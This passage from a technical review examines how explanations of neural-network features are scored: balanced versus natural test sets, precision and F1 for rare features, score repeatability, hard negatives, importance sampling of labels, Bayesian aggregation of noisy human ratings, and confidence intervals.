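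A larger sample would not fix this for rare features. At a firing rate of 0.1%, doubling the number of positive labels in the full data lowers the expected correlation by about 0.29 on natural data, but by only about 0.001 on a test set that is half positives.

Their ranking study supports this. With top-and-random sampling, correlation's average ranking score drops from 0.877 to 0.661, about the same as recall's 0.672. Spearman correlation still scores poorly, but it improves from 0.085 to 0.342, presumably because the firings now supply half of the ranks instead of a tiny fraction.

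### Highly scored explanations with low F1

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested how reliable a high top-and-random score is. Bills and colleagues had explained about 300,000 neurons, of which about 1,700 had a score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues took 300 of these 1,700 neurons and built two test sets for each.

- For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired on them.
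- For recall, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation.

Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56, even though these were the best 0.6% of explanations. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one test sentence but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia. Explanations assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones carried information. Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but those scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would weaken any relationship.

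Huang and colleagues explain the gap with an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose explanation is "2000 and 2001". The original score used five top examples and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random examples will include such a text only about 0.5% of the time. The explanation therefore almost always gets a perfect score, despite being wrong about one of its two years.

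That argument explains the low precision but not the recall of 0.50, because a score that resembles recall should have been low for explanations that miss half of the firings. The discrepancy likely arises because Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, whereas the original score was based mainly on the strongest activations. Top-and-random correlation is close to recall on the strongest inputs, and high recall is easier to achieve on those than on every input where the feature fires.

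Their own precision figure also differs from precision on ordinary text, because it gives every listed phrase equal weight. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001", the imaginary explanation would have a precision of 0.9 on ordinary text instead of 0.5. Still, their test sets contain inputs that could prove the explanation wrong in either direction, which a handful of random texts usually lacks.

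Test data built around a concept can hide a neuron's activations on other kinds of text. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues described a neuron that seemed to detect titles, with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles explained less than half of its activations. An F1 that high requires precision and recall above 0.9 on the test data, so most of the neuron's other activations must have come from kinds of text that the test data hardly contained, and adding more titles would not have revealed them.

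### Current practice

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes an interpretability score based on 14 sequences per latent. Two are the sequences that activate the latent most, two more are sampled in a way that favours strong activations, and ten are random. A language model predicts which sequences activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score.

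If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%. A judge that recognises only the two strongest sequences scores 86%. The vague label that fits half of everything would score about 64%, so this mix does penalise very broad explanations. It can't penalise moderately broad ones, because ten random sequences will rarely include an input that they wrongly fit. Karvonen and colleagues remark that automated interpretability scores often struggle to separate one autoencoder design from another. The scale probably contributes to this, since a useless explanation can score 71% and each sequence is worth seven points.

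Paulo and colleagues proposed two alternatives to simulation that take less compute. In *detection*, the judge says whether a whole text activates the latent, and the other method, *fuzzing*, is the test with marked tokens. They compared ways of writing explanations by scoring each latent on 100 texts that activate it, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that do not.

Sampling the whole activation range improves on top-and-random sets. It showed that explanations written from only the strongest examples work well for rejecting texts that don't activate the feature, but do worse on texts that activate it weakly. A test on the top examples alone would not have shown this.

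The balance of the test set is harder to defend. Paulo and colleagues criticise simulation for concentrating on activating texts when these are less than 0.01% of the relevant ones, and they say that detection measures both precision and recall. But precision on their test set is little evidence of precision when only 0.01% of texts are positive. At that rate, the judge with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would be right in about one of every 500 positive predictions.

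Other groups have adopted the design with changes. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, use up to 64 positives and 64 negatives and report balanced accuracy. They take both the positives and the examples their model uses to write the explanation from the upper half of the activation range, so the test doesn't measure whether the explanation fits activations in the lower half.

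The smallest recent test set is in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), which scores each explanation on four active and four inactive texts of 128 tokens. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active texts that the explanation matches and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. One advantage over F1 is that an explanation that matches every text scores 0, rather than the 0.67 it would get from F1 on a balanced set.

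But "black cat" and the vague label would tie at about 0.67, because both have shares of 0.5 and 1, in opposite order. Four negatives also reveal very little about any one feature. An explanation that wrongly matches 10% of inactive texts has about a 66% chance of matching none of the four. Wang and colleagues average over 1,000 features for each method, and the resulting 4,000 inactive texts are enough to compare average false positive rates of a few percent, but not to tell whether the explanations would be precise if positives were as rare as they are in real data.

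### Averages weighted by firing frequency

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders and related networks whose latents can only be 0 or 1, and asked whether this makes the latents easier to explain. They reported F1 instead of accuracy, which they considered misleading because latents are inactive far more often than active. But they calculated F1 on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per latent, so their test sets did not have this imbalance.

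Such a set can miss cases where a word named in the explanation appears but the latent does not activate. In one of their own examples, a binary latent explained as the verb "search" and its variants got perfect scores, but one of the texts that activate it also contains the word "Search" at a place where the latent does not activate.

They also averaged the scores in two ways. The plain mean counts every latent once. The frequency-weighted mean counts each latent in proportion to how often it fires:

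weighted mean = Σ πₖsₖ / Σ πₖ,

where πₖ is the firing rate of latent k and sₖ is its score. Suppose 999 latents fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.3. The plain mean is 0.90 and the weighted mean 0.70, because that one latent accounts for a third of all firings.

Binary latents matched or beat continuous ones on the unweighted mean fuzzing score in every layer tested, but continuous latents were slightly ahead on the weighted mean. The binary networks had more latents that fire extremely often, and these tended to have poor explanations. The most frequent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training put information into these frequent latents that would otherwise be in weak activations.

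The right average depends on the use. The plain mean suits someone who opens a random entry in a dictionary of latents, and the weighted mean suits someone who looks at a random token and asks what its active latents mean. Weighting reduces the effect of a rare latent's inflated F1 on the average, but it does not correct the inflation caused by the balanced test set.

### How much a new draw changes

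In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested how repeatable scores of this kind are. They scored latents from two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the explanation, or the wording of the explanation. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. They regard values above 0.75 as good and below 0.5 as poor. The results below are for the smaller model, Pythia-160M.

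| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Purity is a form of inverse AUPRC.

Drawing different examples from the same text was enough to reorder the features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance. The averages did not reflect this, and mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

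For simulation on the same model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that published comparisons of designs may reflect differences in procedure.

A low intraclass correlation can also arise when the features are about equally easy to explain, since there are then few lasting differences between them. That would be a more favorable explanation of the table, but the scores would still not reliably identify the best-explained features. The study also did not vary the share of positives, so the effect of the firing rate on precision and F1 comes on top of the instability it measured.

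### Negatives that resemble the positives

Most of these test sets draw their negatives at random, and random negatives are easy to reject. EleutherAI, the research group that introduced detection and fuzzing, acknowledged in 2024 that random negatives are "a weak signal for precision". For example, if a feature that fires on "don't stop" is explained as "stop", the test seldom shows that the explanation is too broad, because hardly any random text contains "stop".

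The group had some evidence that this matters from asking a language model to write ten texts that fit each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts failed to activate the corresponding latent. Either the model wrote poor examples or the explanations left out something essential.

One remedy is to choose negatives that resemble positives. EleutherAI tried texts that activate a neighbouring latent, one whose direction in the autoencoder is close to that of the latent under test. It put the results in an appendix because two neighbours can fire on the same text, and its method did not fully account for this. Kurochkin and colleagues suggest looking for texts that contain the tokens on which a latent usually fires but don't activate it.

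Fuzzing can also produce difficult negatives, by marking the wrong tokens in a text that does activate the latent. Such negatives make up a quarter of the examples in the mix that Kurochkin and colleagues use. EleutherAI found that its judge was very poor at recognising wrongly marked texts, even when the marked tokens were chosen at random. A low score on these negatives may therefore reflect the judge's limits more than the explanation's.

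Difficult negatives also bias the results, because they are far more common in the test than in real data. Suppose a feature responds only to cats, which appear in 0.1% of inputs, and an evaluator tests the explanation "cat or rabbit" on 1,000 cats and 1,000 rabbits. The explanation is wrong about every rabbit, so its false positive rate appears to be 100%. Reweighting as if the rabbits were a random sample of all inputs without a cat gives a precision of 0.001, but the true precision is 0.5 if rabbits are as common as cats.

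Without the weights, the test gives the correct precision of 0.5, but only because this collection happens to contain as many rabbits as cats. If the million photographs included only ten rabbits, the true precision would be 0.99, but the unweighted test would still give 0.5.

The solution is to keep the two kinds of negatives apart. Let h be the fraction of all inputs that belong to the difficult group, F₁ the false positive rate within that group and F₂ the rate among all other negatives. Then

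precision = πR / [πR + hF₁ + (1 − π − h)F₂].

For "cat or rabbit", π and h are both 0.001, R and F₁ are 1, and F₂ is 0, so the formula gives the correct value of 0.5. This method is a simple case of importance sampling. It requires an estimate of h, and because F₂ still has a weight of nearly 1, a few dozen random negatives are too few to estimate it precisely enough. The evaluator does get an accurate figure for the errors that seemed most likely in advance.

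Reporting only the raw score on difficult negatives makes it risky to compare autoencoders. A dictionary with a million latents will usually contain closer neighbours than one with 16,000, so its latents would be tested against harder negatives and get lower scores, even if their explanations were just as good.

The choice of neighbours also depends on the feature, not the explanation. Rabbits are sensible negatives for a cat feature, and including them would show that the explanation "cat or rabbit" is wrong. But "cat or teapot" is equally wrong, and it gets a perfect score on a test set of cats and rabbits. To catch it, the evaluator has to look for negatives that fit the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did when they had a language model list phrases for each explanation.

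## Estimating a score from few and noisy labels

Every formula so far requires knowing which inputs contain the concept. Computing the activations takes almost no effort, but a person or another model has to label each input for the concept. With a few hundred labels and a rare concept, an evaluator may be unable to measure even a good metric.

If one photograph in 1,000 shows a cat, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing no cats, and a sample of 180 has an 84% chance. Precision and correlation are undefined for a sample with no cats. Finding ten cats takes about 10,000 labels.

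Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, worked out how the number of labels grows with rarity. They treat the concept as the truth, so their recall is precision in the convention used here. To estimate a precision P with standard error w for a concept with rate q, an evaluator needs about

P(1 − P) / (w²q)

random labels. For "cat or rabbit", with a precision of 0.5 and a concept rate of 0.2%, a standard error of 0.05 takes 50,000 labels.

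For an accuracy A, the number is A(1 − A) / w², with no q in the denominator. Accuracy is therefore much easier to measure, but it is still a poor way to tell explanations of rare features apart.

Yan and colleagues derive guarantees that show the same contrast. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of an estimated score is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of inputs that the metric actually uses. For accuracy, m counts every input. For precision, it counts only inputs with the concept, and for IoU, only those where the feature fires or the concept is present. With 10,000 inputs, ten of which contain the concept, and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.014 for accuracy and 0.43 for precision. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller, but a limit of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees very little.

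Searching for the best explanation among all 1,000 candidates takes 2.9 times as many labels for the same limit, because the evaluator has to divide δ by 1,000 to cover every candidate at once.

### Drawing informative inputs more often

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, final version 2026), a crowdsourced study begun in 2025, addresses this cost. It estimates that labelling 50,000 images for one explanation of one neuron costs about $600 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Doing this for a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

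The score being estimated is correlation, the average product of each input's standardised activation āᵢ and standardised label c̄ᵢ. When the concept is rare, most of these products are tiny, so nearly all the labels in a random sample go to inputs that contribute little to the correlation.

Importance sampling spends them differently:

- Give each of the n inputs a sampling probability sᵢ, higher for inputs that are likely to matter.
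- Draw inputs with these probabilities and have people label them.
- Multiply each drawn input's contribution by (1/n) / sᵢ, its natural probability divided by its sampling probability.

An input that is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample therefore counts a tenth as much, so the estimate still applies to the natural data. The previous section's weights for balanced test sets are a special case of this weighting.

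The sampling rule with the least variance makes sᵢ proportional to |āᵢc̄ᵢ|. Nobody can use it directly, because it requires the labels that the study is meant to collect. The researchers replace them with guesses from SigLIP, the model that matches images to text, which can score the whole collection cheaply. Writing gᵢ for the resulting probabilities, their rule is

sᵢ = 0.8gᵢ + 0.2/n.

The second term gives every input some chance of being drawn. Without it, an image that SigLIP wrongly scored at zero could never be drawn, and no weight could correct for its absence. The second term also limits every weight to at most 5.

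In a simplified case, ten of 10,000 photographs show cats, ten show rabbits, and the feature fires on the cats. The explanation being tested is "cat or rabbit". SigLIP flags 100 photographs as possible matches, including all 20 real ones, and the guided part of the rule samples evenly from those 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 9,900 |
| Chance of each photograph per draw | 0.00802 | 0.00002 |
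| Weight | 0.0125 | 5 |
| Expected share of 100 draws | 80 | 20 |

Suppose that the 80 flagged draws include eight cats and eight rabbits, and that the other 20 include neither. In the raw sample, 16% of the photographs fit the explanation. Weighting changes this to 16 × 0.0125 / 100, or 0.2%, which is the true concept rate. The estimated precision of 0.5 and correlation of 0.71 are also correct, and the estimates use 100 labels instead of 10,000.

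The method is much less reliable when SigLIP misses an example of the concept. If there is one more rabbit, which SigLIP did not flag, about one in 500 studies of 100 draws each will include it. In that study, the rabbit's weight of 5 raises the estimated concept rate to 5.2% and lowers the estimated correlation to 0.13. The other 499 studies miss the rabbit, so it has no effect on their estimates. The estimated concept rate is still right on average across studies.

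Estimates of most of the scores discussed here are slightly off even on average. Marchant and Rubinstein point out that precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation are each computed from several averages, and that such estimates are generally biased in small samples. They prove that the weighted estimates converge to the true values as labels accumulate. Their method also updates the sampling probabilities after each batch of labels, so a poor initial guess has less lasting effect.

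Guided sampling helps more when SigLIP detects the concept well. The 2026 study simulated this for 2,048 neurons, with 180 inputs per neuron and no rater errors. For the half of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP detects almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.99), guided sampling cut the average relative error of the correlation from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP's detection was close to chance, the error was 27% with or without guidance.

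### Raters who make mistakes

Human labels are also wrong fairly often. *Beyond Top Activations* reports an error rate of about 23% on Mechanical Turk. These errors are a bigger problem when the concept is rare. If only ten of 10,000 inputs are positive, labelers with this error rate would give about eight correct "yes" answers and 2,300 false ones.

If those answers are treated as correct, an exact explanation of a feature that fires on the ten positives has a correlation of 0.04 instead of 1. Taking the majority of three raters lowers the error rate to 13%, which still leaves over 1,300 false positives. Even nine raters would leave about 350 if they err independently.

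Majority voting fails because it ignores how rare the concept is, which Bayes' rule takes into account. A "yes" is 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.35, times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent. Each "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the concept is present by about 3.35, and each "no" divides them by the same number. The next table gives the probability that the concept is present when all raters answer "yes".

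| Probability before any rating | One "yes" | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 37% | 66% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.6% |

The researchers use these probabilities as graded labels. With a starting probability (the *prior*) of 5%, two "yes" votes and one "no" give a label of only 0.15, whereas majority voting would count them as a full positive.

They tried two kinds of prior. The uniform prior gives every image the same 5% chance of being positive. This is far too high for many concepts, but the exact value matters little, since changing it mostly rescales the labels and correlation doesn't depend on scale. In the example with ten positives and three raters, the expected correlation for the exact explanation is about 0.12 when the prior is 5% and 0.13 when it is the true rate of 0.1%. Majority voting gives 0.07.

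The other prior comes from SigLIP and differs between images. If SigLIP gives an image a 30% chance of showing the concept, three "yes" votes raise that chance to 94%. If SigLIP gives the image a 0.01% chance, the same votes raise it to only 0.4%. This prior removes many more false positives than any uniform prior can, provided SigLIP is right.

Importance sampling can also amplify rater errors. In the cats and rabbits example, about 20 of the 100 drawn photographs have a weight of 5. With one rater each, four or five of them would get a false "yes", and each would distort the score as much as the missed rabbit did. This helps explain why guided sampling and Bayesian aggregation work far better together than apart. In the researchers' simulation, Bayesian aggregation without guided sampling needed 25 times as many ratings as the combination to reach the same error, and random sampling with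 majority voting needed 40 times as many.

The formula assumes that raters err independently, which is doubtful. A photograph of a wolf may fool all three people looking for dogs, in which case the second and third votes add little information to the first. The researchers also tried a model in which the error rate varies between images and concepts, but it did slightly worse than the simple one. Agreement between raters was low in the main study. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. When three of the researchers rated images for the validation test, kappa was 0.77, so more careful raters might help as much as better statistics.

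### What the saving bought

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that guided sampling reduces the number of inputs about 13-fold and Bayesian aggregation reduces the number of ratings per input about threefold, which together lower the cost about 40-fold. Their study cost $2,160 and would have cost about $90,000 with random sampling and majority voting.

The estimated savings have fallen considerably. The 2025 workshop abstract by Oikarinen and colleagues gave savings of about 30-fold and fivefold, and the first version of the study put the cost at $720 instead of $108,000. Their poster that summer gave a total saving of about 60-fold, from $45,000 to $800. The study's first version used 90 inputs per explanation and two raters per input, while the final version used 180 inputs and three raters. The final figures are the better basis for budgeting a similar study.

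The study covered 100 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, both trained on ImageNet. Five methods explained every neuron, giving 1,000 explanations at $2.16 each. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one concept. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose concepts from a list, while Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write descriptions. The table gives average correlations.

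| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, as in the first version. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests this is because it was the only one of the five methods optimised to explain the whole range of activations. The methods based on language models focus on the strongest activations and tend to produce overly specific descriptions.

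All of the scores are low, which the researchers take as a sign that explanations or networks need to improve. That is probably true, but rater errors must also account for some of the low scores. Changing the prior alone moves the top method's score on ViT-B-16 from 0.245 to 0.102, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of any score.

### Whether SigLIP favours the winner

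This study used SigLIP to score the methods in the preliminary round that selected these five, to guide the sampling and to supply one of the priors. The winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP's labels to choose its concepts. If SigLIP labels mountain goats as sheep, the method may choose "sheep" for a neuron that responds to goats, and the SigLIP prior will then bias the score estimated from the raters' labels in favour of that wrong explanation.

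Linear Explanations also leads with the uniform prior, which contains nothing from SigLIP, but its lead is much smaller. On ViT-B-16, its advantage over CLIP-Dissect drops from 0.088 to 0.008, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 43% of the time if the methods were equally good. On ResNet-50, that probability is 6%. Its advantage over the other three methods is statistically significant on both networks.

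A smaller lead under the uniform prior doesn't prove favouritism, because that prior leaves more noise in the labels, which lowers every score and brings the methods closer together. MAIA's score on ViT-B-16 fell by about the same proportion as the winner's, even though MAIA relies on a language model rather than SigLIP for its descriptions.

The preliminary round also included a version of Linear Explanations that uses dataset labels instead of SigLIP's. With SigLIP as the judge, this version scored 0.270 on ViT-B-16, well ahead of CLIP-Dissect's 0.185. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.179, slightly behind CLIP-Dissect (0.190) and INVERT (0.187), while the version with SigLIP's labels scored 0.241. So the approach seems to have merit on ViT-B-16, but its lead on ResNet-50 may depend on taking labels from the same model that serves as the judge.

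Even with the uniform prior, SigLIP still guides the sampling. Weighting corrects on average for inputs that contain the concept but that SigLIP fails to flag, but a sample of 180 will usually miss them, as with the unflagged rabbit. A cleaner test would choose the inputs by activation alone and use the uniform prior. In simulations, sampling in proportion to the squared activation was much better than random sampling, though not as good as using SigLIP. As far as the published results show, nobody has repeated the human study this way.

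It would probably need more human ratings too. In a validation test on ten neurons with known ImageNet labels, SigLIP's labels alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation with a uniform prior. The main study collected 540, so its human check on SigLIP was somewhat less accurate than SigLIP itself, at least for the ordinary objects in that test.

### Reporting scores that rest on few positives

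A score from ten positives should always come with a measure of uncertainty, yet *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) observes that researchers often report accuracy, F1 and similar metrics without one. For precision and recall, an exact binomial interval is easy to compute. If an evaluator randomly samples inputs with the concept and checks whether the feature fires on each, the intervals for precision are as follows.

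| Feature fires on | Estimated precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The usual large-sample formula, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a score of ten out of ten an interval of zero width. Hong and colleagues also provide large-sample intervals for F1 and the Matthews correlation, but their theory excludes metrics at extremes such as 0% or 100%. Rare concepts often produce such values because they have so few positives.

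Their main concern is data that come in clusters, such as several scans of one patient. Tokens from one document and frames from one video are clustered too. Suppose that 100 inputs with the concept come from ten documents, ten from each, and that outcomes within a document have a correlation of 0.5. These 100 inputs are only about as informative as 18 independent ones. Treating the document as the unit, in the variance formula or when resampling, gives an interval that accounts for this correlation. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, methods that ignored the clusters underestimated the uncertainty.

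When two explanations are scored on the same inputs, an interval for the difference between their scores is more useful than a separate interval for each. Both scores vary with the sample, and much of that variation cancels in the difference. Wide, overlapping intervals for the separate scores therefore don't show that the explanations are equally good.

Yan and colleagues apply resampling to the choice of explanation. They draw many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and choose the best concept for each. This produces a set of plausible concepts with a stated probability of including the right one. If "cat" is the best concept in 60% of the draws and "black cat" in the rest, the set is more informative than a single name. However, resampling can't create positives that the original data lack. If a dataset has only three positives, about one draw in 20 contains none of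 them.

Importance sampling needs one more figure, the number of labelled inputs that the selection model did not flag. In the cat and rabbit case, none of the 20 unflagged photographs that were labelled fitted the explanation. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of all unflagged photographs could still fit it, although the estimated concept rate was 0.2%. The uniform part of the study's sampling rule supplies about 36 draws per explanation, and finding no positives among them only rules out rates above 8%. A tighter claim about a rare concept depends on assuming that SigLIP found nearly all of the concept's examples.
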